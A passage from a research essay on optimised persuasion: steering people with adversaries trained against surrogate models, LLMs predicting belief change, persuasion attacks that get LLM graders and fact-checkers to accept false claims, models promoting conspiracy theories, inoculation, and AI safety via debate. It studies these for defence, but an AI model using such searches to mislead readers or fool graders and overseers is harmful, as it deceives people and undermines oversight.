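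| Surrogate's errors | Agreement with the reader | Transfer rate $t$ | Arguments shown to readers per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the reader's | 90.5% | 5% | 20 |
| Half of them shared | 95% | 50% | 2 |
| All of them shared | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A surrogate that agrees with the reader nine times out of ten can be useless, yet slightly more agreement can cut the work tenfold. Similarly, in Veerabadran and colleagues' tests on images, alterations that usually swayed an unrelated network had only a slight effect on human participants. A longer search can produce worse results because it favours arguments that the surrogate overrates, as in Gao and colleagues' falling curves.

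### Steering people in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) carried out all four steps on people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, using games instead of arguments. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict each player's next move. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had proposed such networks in *Models that learn how humans learn* because the networks can imitate human choices without a theory of how people learn.

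The researchers then froze this simulated player and trained a second network, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. For the first game, they tried training runs of up to 900,000 steps, far too many to run with real players. Finally, new people played against the trained adversary.

In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could influence players only through the timing of rewards. It placed rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

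The second game had 350 rounds. Players pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and got no information about the player. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players couldn't just stay alert for a short stretch.

The third game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some with a trustee. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee decided how much to send back. One adversary, playing the trustee, tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another tried to make the two sides' earnings equal.

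| Game | People used to train the model | New players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, selfish trustee | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned more than one that repaid at random |
| Trust, fair trustee | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

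In the first game, the adversary got the simulated player to choose the target 76.4% of the time. With real people, its advantage over an even split was about three quarters as large. The effect in the second game was much smaller, at roughly two extra errors in 350 rounds.

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested a surrogate with the wrong weaknesses and found that the strategies that steer it are mostly different from those that steer the simulated human. They trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates each option's payoff and updates the estimate after every reward. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target option 73.4% of the time, but got the simulated human to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the simulated human got Q-learning to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

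Dezfouli and colleagues simulated the players with very small networks, using ten units for the first game, eight for the second and three for the third. They kept the networks small because an adversary tends to push the surrogate into situations that ordinary play never reached, where its predictions about people may be poor. If the steering fails, they suggest adding people's responses to the adversary to the training data, refitting the surrogate and searching again.

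It isn't clear that a game this simple needs a trained surrogate. The two-squares game came from an academic contest in which entrants tried to bias players' choices under the same rules. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry built on a hunch that people like regularity. Rewards on the target square followed a pattern that broke off whenever the player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's rate with different players.

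Accounts of who won the contest conflict. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their rule beat every other entry, but the organisers' analysis, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models shaped behaviour best. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* says the winner was a schedule based on CATIE, a model that combines several known tendencies in how people choose. The contest had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and schedules that responded to the player, which may explain the disagreement. In a more complex setting, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, found that a learned model steered human teams better than a hand-built cognitive model.

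### How far a choice game is from an argument

Every reward in the two-squares game was genuine, but the timing misled players about which square was more rewarding. An advocate can similarly mislead with a selection of true facts.

In most other ways, the game is far easier to attack. The adversary had four possible moves in each round (reward both squares, either one, or neither), and ten units were enough to predict the player's response fairly well. A surrogate for a reader has to predict how any possible paragraph would affect a person whose existing beliefs are mostly unknown. The players also had no stated claim to check and only pennies at stake. These experiments are good evidence that the method works with an accurate surrogate, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can build one for arguments.

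### Language models as stand-ins for readers

A language model is the obvious substitute for a human reader, since it can read any argument and give a verdict. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion, invite replies and mark the ones that changed their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Each model played the part of the poster and judged the replies one at a time.

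The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so an attacker who checks an argument against several models gets less independent confirmation than they might expect from the number of models.

Small changes to the instructions also changed the surrogate's judgments a lot. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to respond as the post's author, it accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real author. When they asked it to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer, it accepted only about 17% of those replies, but it also rejected about 76% of the replies that had persuaded the author.

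Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because a reply can persuade someone who never marks it, and the models had no information about the people beyond their posts. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave their models more information. They had 391 people in Britain give their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three comments on each. Six models then simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial opinion.

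Given the real starting opinion, five of the six models predicted the final one with no clear overall bias. This was an easy test, because people often kept the opinion they started with. The typical error was still between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models predicted changes of opinion more often than they occurred, but the predicted changes were smaller. When the models also had to predict the starting opinion, all six failed. Leaving out the demographic and personality details did not consistently make the predictions worse.

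An attacker mainly needs a surrogate to rank arguments, and here the models did not predict participants' rankings. Participants and models each ranked the three comments by how convincing they were. The average correlation between a person's ranking and that of a model simulating that person was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 0 means no relation. But participants also disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, while each model gave much the same ranking whichever person it was simulating. If readers rank the comments differently, no single ranking can match them all. The result could therefore mean that the models misjudge people, or that these comments differed little in general appeal.

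One of the models' errors is the kind that would waste an attacker's time. Pohl and colleagues showed half the participants a statement in favour of a basic income and half a statement against it. After participants read the comments, support fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.36 and 0.43 points. Gemini 3 Flash predicted a fall of 0.54 points for the group shown the favourable statement and 0.05 for the other. An attacker searching against this surrogate might settle on wording that has no such effect on people.

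A generally capable model is not necessarily a good substitute for a human reader. In tests by Pohl and colleagues, larger models usually made smaller errors than others in the same family, but newer and more capable models from different families did not always do better. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports that a predictor built from measurable features of rhetoric, such as evidence and appeals to authority, is competitive with GPT-4o at predicting which arguments persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues picked replies using a model trained on people's actual changes of belief, and this increased persuasion a little.

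### Cues that sway models and cues that sway people

Models and people respond to some of the same features of an argument. Chen and colleagues measured how features of a forum reply were related to its success. In the table, a figure above 1 means that replies with more of the feature persuaded more often, and a figure below 1 means less often.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
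| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that differ from those in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite language, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |

A search against these models would correctly learn to write long replies with links, but wrongly learn to stay close to what the reader had already written. The models also seemed to respond less to emotion than people did. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of people but only 24% of the simulated ones, although this rests on some 60 replies. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to credibility persuaded 43% of people and 49% of the simulated ones. All these figures are associations, and a longer reply may persuade because it has more content rather than because it is long.

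*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deliberately added persuasive remarks to wrong solutions to mathematics problems and had 14 language models grade them from 0 to 5. Appeals to consistency, such as a remark that the method matched reasoning the grader had supported in the past, raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of four graders and six problem sets. Pointing out the effort behind the solution raised it in 23, and appeals to pity in only seven. Larger graders were not much less susceptible, and warnings in the instructions helped only partly.

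The effects were small, however. The largest rise, about 8%, took GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set from 3.88 to 4.19. The graders were already giving these flawed solutions well over half marks, so the added remarks inflated the scores less than the failure to spot or penalise the errors did. No human graders scored the same solutions, so the experiment can't show whether the remarks would also sway people.

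Automated fact-checkers are much more vulnerable to an attacker who can choose among several versions of a claim. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* compares an attacker who picks one of 15 persuasion techniques at random with one who tries all 15 on the fact-checker and keeps the best. The fact-checker was given the relevant evidence, and the figures cover false claims that it had correctly rejected in their original wording. The formula column gives $1-(1-q)^{15}$, the earlier rule for independent tries.

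| Set of claims | Accepted, random technique | Accepted, best of 15 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (short claims) | 7.0% | 75.9% | 66% |
| FEVEROUS (longer claims, more evidence) | 3.9% | 43.4% | 45% |

The rule fits surprisingly well, given that some techniques work far better than others. Vagueness was the most effective, getting 38% of the short false claims accepted. For example, replacing "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months" makes a false claim harder to contradict. Repetition came second, at 25%. Repetition also makes statements seem truer to people, but here it often worked by restating the part of the claim that was true. Emotionally loaded language and attacks on someone's reputation hardly ever worked once the fact-checker had the evidence.

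Vague wording and slogans did the most damage to two quite different systems for finding evidence. When all the techniques were ranked by the damage they did, the rankings for the two systems were closely correlated (0.83 and 0.89 on the two sets of claims). By contrast, Pohl and colleagues found correlations near zero between models and people, so an attack that works on every available model may still fail on a person, although ranking techniques is easier than ranking individual comments.

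### Finding the weaknesses first

A defender can follow the attacker's four steps, using claims already known to be false. An organisation that relies on a panel of reviewers could train a surrogate on their past verdicts, use it to search for the most convincing arguments for 50 false claims, and, with the reviewers' prior consent, slip those arguments into their normal work. Afterwards, it could tell the reviewers which claims were false and ask what had convinced them, which an attacker can seldom do.

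Models of the reader may help identify ways to correct errors in judgment. For example, when the fact-checker was given evidence, the share of short false claims that got past it under a randomly chosen technique fell from 31% to 7%. Musaffar and colleagues suggest removing parts of a model of human trust one at a time to see which biases matter most, so that an assistant could help people correct for them.

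The defender has a harder task than the attacker, who needs only one argument that works. Searching with a surrogate can't expose errors that the reviewers make but the surrogate doesn't, so if the search finds nothing, the reviewers may be careful or the surrogate may be a poor model of them. To check, the defender can give the reviewers two sets of arguments for false claims, one selected using the surrogate and one of ordinary arguments. If they accept 30% of the selected arguments and 5% of the ordinary ones, the surrogate has helped find arguments that are unusually good at misleading them. If they accept 5% of both, the defender still doesn't know how they would respond to arguments found by a better search.

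Each repair also changes the judge, so the defender has to collect new verdicts, refit the surrogate and search for attacks again. Even after many rounds, a new attack may succeed, as one did against the Go program KataGo.

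## How people resist bad arguments

People can resist a bad argument by distrusting whoever is making it, checking the claim against what they know, or refusing to believe it even if they can't find the flaw. They can also take more time, talk to other people, or learn to recognise common tricks. Most of these defences also stop people from accepting some arguments that are right.

### Distrusting the source or the claim

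*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people evolved ways to avoid being misinformed. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by lying, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore them. People still listen to each other, so they must be able to filter what they hear. The paper distinguishes vigilance towards the source (whether the speaker is competent and honest) from vigilance towards the content (whether the claim fits what the listener already knows).

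Hugo Mercier extended the evolutionary argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he claims that people are hard to persuade and that most propaganda and advertising fails. Some of the best evidence comes from elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on US campaigns, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on how people vote in general elections. But voters usually know which party they prefer, and campaigns test only a few messages. The evolutionary argument also concerns speakers who get a few tries, so it provides little evidence about an opponent who can try thousands of arguments.

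People learn to distrust an unreliable source, at least when they can tell it was wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly while an advocate argued for the right or the wrong answer to each. When the advocate was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate at which people followed its wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question. The rate for correct advice did not clearly fall. People who had confidently rejected one of the model's wrong answers took its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop with human advocates.

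Without outside feedback, people can fail completely to discount an assistant that has given them bad advice. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the last conversation was about a question the student felt unsure of. GPT-4.5 won about 90% of these conversations with students who had received no feedback, whether its earlier advice had always been right or always wrong. With students who had received feedback, it won 95% if its earlier advice had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. Students who received feedback after consistently wrong advice knew that the assistant was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

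Noticing bad arguments did not make students distrust their source. In the third experiment, some students got no feedback. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They were rejecting many of its false arguments, yet those who had heard only false arguments were no harder to persuade in the fifth conversation. Even if a reader does learn to distrust a source, the attacker can get around this by using a different name.

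### Refusing a conclusion without refuting the argument

The philosopher G. E. Moore defended a more stubborn response. A sceptic might start from plausible principles about perception and conclude that nobody can know that a pencil exists. Moore replied that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed, and because he was more certain of this than of the principles, he concluded that at least one of them had to be false.

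This is a legitimate way to reason. If premises $S_1,\dots,S_n$ logically imply a conclusion $C$, then

$$P(C) \geq P(S_1,\dots,S_n)$$

Suppose a reader thinks each of a valid argument's three premises is 95% likely and its conclusion 1% likely. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the chance that all three premises are true should be at least 85%, however they are related, and the conclusion should be at least that likely. The reader can either raise their belief in the conclusion or lower their belief in the premises, even without knowing which premise is wrong. Someone who knows that RSA-2048 has prime factors can likewise reject the obfuscated argument that it doesn't, without finding the false premise.

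Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, recommends a similar policy to people who have no such certainty. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls a friend's complaint that many people lack the skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander thinks teaching them this skill would be a terrible idea, because a skilled arguer could then make them believe almost anything. He found unorthodox books on ancient history convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and the replies to the rebuttals too. He concluded that in this field, finding an argument convincing told him almost nothing about whether it was true, and he decided to stay with the mainstream view.

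A stronger search does not weaken this defence, because the reader's answer no longer depends on how good the argument sounds. The reader also gives up little evidence, since an argument selected by a long enough search is hardly evidence at all, as with the strict judge described earlier. But the policy also protects false beliefs, because a committed believer in a conspiracy theory can use Moore's reply against every correction. Critics of Alexander's essay add that the policy makes sense mainly for remote or abstract subjects, where people can't test the conclusion themselves. Alexander is glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, because otherwise nobody would discover when a basic assumption is wrong.

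### Slow reasoning and discussion

More thought helps people reject some simple falsehoods. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook had people judge headlines quickly while remembering a pattern, then judge them again without time pressure. The extra thought reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of how much they enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation.

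Discussion can help much more. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose A alone or A and 4, but the answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. When Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a puzzle of this kind, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) found that arguments explain the success of such groups better than the confidence of whoever has the right answer does.

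Laughlin and Ellis (1986) describe when a group member with the right answer can be expected to persuade the others. The group needs enough information and shared rules for judging a solution, the member needs the ability and time to demonstrate it, and the others must be able to recognise it as correct. The card puzzle meets these conditions because anyone can see that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. An obfuscated argument does not meet them because nobody can point to the mistake.

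### Practice against known tricks

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to a virus, by being exposed to a weakened form of it first. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of this training, called inoculation. Issue-specific inoculation prepares people for particular false claims, while technique-based inoculation teaches them to recognise methods such as cherry-picking. Someone searching for new arguments can easily avoid the first kind. The second covers more, but it prepares people only for tricks the trainers know about, much as KataGo's extra training covered only known attacks.

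The training also wears off. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes the training's effects as having something like a half-life unless people repeat it. *When Truth Misleads* says people may dismiss the training if they distrust the institution behind it.

A bigger worry is that inoculation may make people suspicious of everything. For example, a reader might believe 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before training. If training makes this reader stricter by half a standard deviation but no better at telling the two apart, they will believe 63% of the true headlines and 23% of the false ones. Researchers who tested only false headlines would conclude that the training had worked very well.

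Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two games in which players learn manipulation techniques by using them. They found that players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. Because of this concern, the designers of the escape-room games in *Does the Story Matter?* (2025) tried a different approach based on storytelling and reflection.

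A larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2025) is more favourable. It combined 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that the training made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Inoculation therefore probably does teach people something on average, although particular games may not. Most of these experiments used short news items, which contain much less than an argument optimised for one reader.

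Preparation can make some language models stricter without making them better at separating true from false items. *Beyond Belief* (2026) measured this ability using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Three kinds of preparation, one of which consisted of unrelated messages, made LLaMA-3.1-8B noticeably stricter but changed its AUC of 0.672 by less than 0.005. For Gemma-2-27B, machine-written examples of misinformation lowered the AUC by 0.072, while a plain warning raised it by 0.061.

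### What caution costs

Image classifiers can also lose accuracy when they are made robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple artificial task. One strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many weak features each carry little information, but together they give the right label more than 99% of the time. The attacker can shift every weak feature enough to make it point toward the opposite label.

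To beat 95%, a classifier has to follow the weak features when the strong one is wrong. But an attacked input on which the strong feature is right looks the same as an ordinary input from the other class on which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier that handles the ordinary case correctly will therefore fall for the attack. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

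$$\text{accuracy under attack} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases. For a reader, the strong feature might be a fact they can look up, and the weak ones might be fluency, confidence and technical detail. Ignoring style would lower this reader's accuracy by four percentage points in ordinary life but keep it at 95% under attack.

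Real classifiers at the time showed a similar loss of accuracy. On a standard set of small pictures with ten classes, Madry and colleagues (2017) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from about 95% to 87%. Researchers now mostly attribute such losses to limited data and imperfect training methods. Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that in common datasets, pictures from different classes differ by more than an attacker is allowed to change, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 74% under attack, using artificially generated training pictures and much more computing power.

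People may be able to resist bad arguments while rejecting fewer true claims if they learn more about a subject instead of becoming suspicious of everything. Refusing to believe any surprising claim means rejecting all the true ones, but it can still produce fewer mistakes than accepting every argument that seems sound. Suppose a reader can find no flaw in 80% of arguments for true surprising claims and 40% of arguments for false ones. If five in every 100 such claims are true, a reader who believes whatever they can't refute makes 39 mistakes, 38 of them by accepting false claims. A reader who refuses all 100 makes five. With these error rates, refusal produces fewer mistakes when fewer than a third of the surprising claims are true.

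But those five mistakes could matter more than the other 39. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. He was right, but most geologists didn't accept it until the 1960s, and many of them had sensible reasons for doubt.

### Whether truth has an advantage

People who are cautious about persuasive arguments would reject fewer true ones if true arguments were naturally more convincing than false ones. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gives some reason to hope that they are. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds in a conversation of about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more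 in the second. In the first experiment, the change was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 and 1,346 people, and still report a reduction of about 20%. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate the correction.

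Evidence seems to account for most of the persuasive effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the dialogues while changing one feature at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. They found no detectable difference when they warned participants that the model would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of the replies, although the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. In a second experiment, one tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

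Responding to evidence protects people only if they can tell real evidence from invented evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, average belief started at 55, so it could rise about as much as it could fall. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false. Those experiments had 1,092, 814 and 818 participants, and a fourth, with 1,272, compared newer models.

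| Model | Change when arguing against the theory | Change when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage when the models could lie. But large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth in the first experiment, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A follow-up conversation that corrected the model's false claims also brought belief down to 5.8 points below where it had started, though people misled outside an experiment seldom get an immediate, point-by-point correction.

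Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its success in promoting the theories by almost two-thirds. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, although only about 6% of its claims under this instruction were clearly false. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

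Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against theories the researchers told it to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. In this case, truth's advantage came from the model's behaviour, not from the readers.

Readers do contribute when they know something about the question. The quiz by Liu and colleagues gives this picture of how often people answered correctly:

| Advocate | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
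|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People without an advocate got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. But its true arguments changed a larger share of the answers they could affect. They corrected a net 41% of the answers that would have been wrong without Claude, while its false arguments reversed only 22% of those that would have been right. Some of that gap may arise because people who are wrong tend to be less sure of themselves.

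Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from their four experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant. The model won 81% of those in which it argued for the truth and 71% of the rest. They estimated this gap at about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's predicted success fell from 82% to 60% against people who were right to begin with, but only from 83% to 77% against people who were wrong.

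Truth's advantage may also have come partly from models conceding. Across the four experiments, models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 where they defended the truth. About half of these concessions were on one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches a certain size on day 10. The model had to argue that the starter was half that size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, but the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. None of these experiments picked the most convincing of many arguments. Searching through more arguments would probably turn up little support for the sourdough answer, but it would turn up far more on a subject where the reader can't calculate the answer.

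## Whether an opposing debater exposes the flaw

In those conversations, the model argued alone. A reader who can't work out the answer might do better with a second advocate who gains by finding the first one's mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, a person picks the winner, and each system learns to do whatever wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

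### Why a weak judge might be enough

Suppose Alice overstates how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576. The judge can't count them all, but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They split that half again in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge can check it and catch Alice.

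In the notation used earlier, a lone advocate for a false claim $c$ looks for the argument $a$ that judge $J$ finds most convincing. With an opponent, the argument also has to survive the best reply $b$:

$$\max_a \; p_J(c \mid a) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \max_a \min_b \; p_J(c \mid a, b)$$

If every argument for a false claim has a reply that makes the judge reject it, the second value stays low however many arguments the advocate tries. The judge only has to recognise the flaw when the opponent points it out.

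An opponent makes the advocate's search useless only by finding the flaw every time. An opponent who refutes 95% of the arguments that would have fooled the judge has the same effect as making the judge 20 times better at rejecting falsehoods, so the advocate can compensate with about 20 times as many tries. Bob also has to know which half of Alice's range is wrong, which he can't work out when her argument is obfuscated.

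Irving and colleagues tested the idea using a neural network as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One player claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. Before each move, both players explored 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge itself to score them, a search that nobody could run against a person.

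The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Part of the gain may come from the judge having an easier question, comparing two digits instead of ten. The honest player's success with six pixels fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

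This is good evidence that an honest opponent can protect a weak judge from a strong search, at least when all the evidence shown is genuine. Human judges have other weaknesses. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes a falsehood might reject any rebuttal, and that an AI system might find words that make a person act dangerously. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do that, so they suggested keeping statements short enough for the opponent to warn the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that a compelling lie may win debates about matters such as immigration policy, where no check is as simple as looking up one number.

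### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In early experiments with people, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about long stories, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In the paper's own experiment, debaters could quote evidence and judges could ask questions, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an assigned answer.

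In 2024 Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models that could read a story hidden from the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate, so the honest side must have gained more from this than the dishonest side did.

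That is some of the more direct evidence for the central claim, but the debaters could offer unusually useful material: genuine quotations from a text the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text. Some of the benefit therefore came from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

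### Rhetorical tricks with an opponent present

The jargon result mentioned earlier comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, which tested whether such tricks still work in a debate. Language models argued over four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's later turns so that they kept returning to a fact from the opening (anchoring), contained a fallacy, used jargon or were longer. They rewrote the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others, producing 68 debates in all. Each of 369 people read one debate without seeing the story, then chose a suspect, earning an extra 50 cents if they were correct.

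| Side using a trick | People | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap between the last two rows. But compared with the plain debates, tricks gained the second speaker about 21 points and the first speaker nothing. This difference may be due to chance, because so few people read the plain debates, or tricks may mainly help whichever side is behind.

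No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, with only about 75 people per trick. The longer versions gave another reason with supporting facts, so people who found them more convincing weren't necessarily making a mistake.

The researchers had screened these debates with six language models. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model switched to the side with the trick and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated another. In a debate about a missing school trophy, five of the six models picked the culprit at first, but none did after the other side adopted jargon. This was in effect a short search against surrogate models, and the tricks it selected also worked on people. Since nobody tested the rejected versions on people, we can't tell how much the screening added to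 the tricks' effect.

More importantly, Liu and colleagues left the opponent's turns unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment gives good evidence that hearing an opposing case doesn't cancel a rhetorical trick, but it didn't test whether an opponent could cancel the trick by attacking it.

After giving their verdict, 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the biased side without help. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a trick may protect people, or people may find more fault with a side they have just voted against. Those who identified the biased side were no better at naming the culprit (52% against 51%). People also reported bias almost as often in plain debates (49%) as in manipulated ones (55%).

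People named the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. They also found that people chose the side with the trick more often when it spoke first (67% against 50%). But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so the first speaker may have had the stronger case in most of them.

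### Debate compared with a single advocate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate corrects people's existing mistakes. They recruited 507 people and used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, and the researchers showed each debate in both orders. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an assigned statement and the participant could question that copy.

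| Procedure | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
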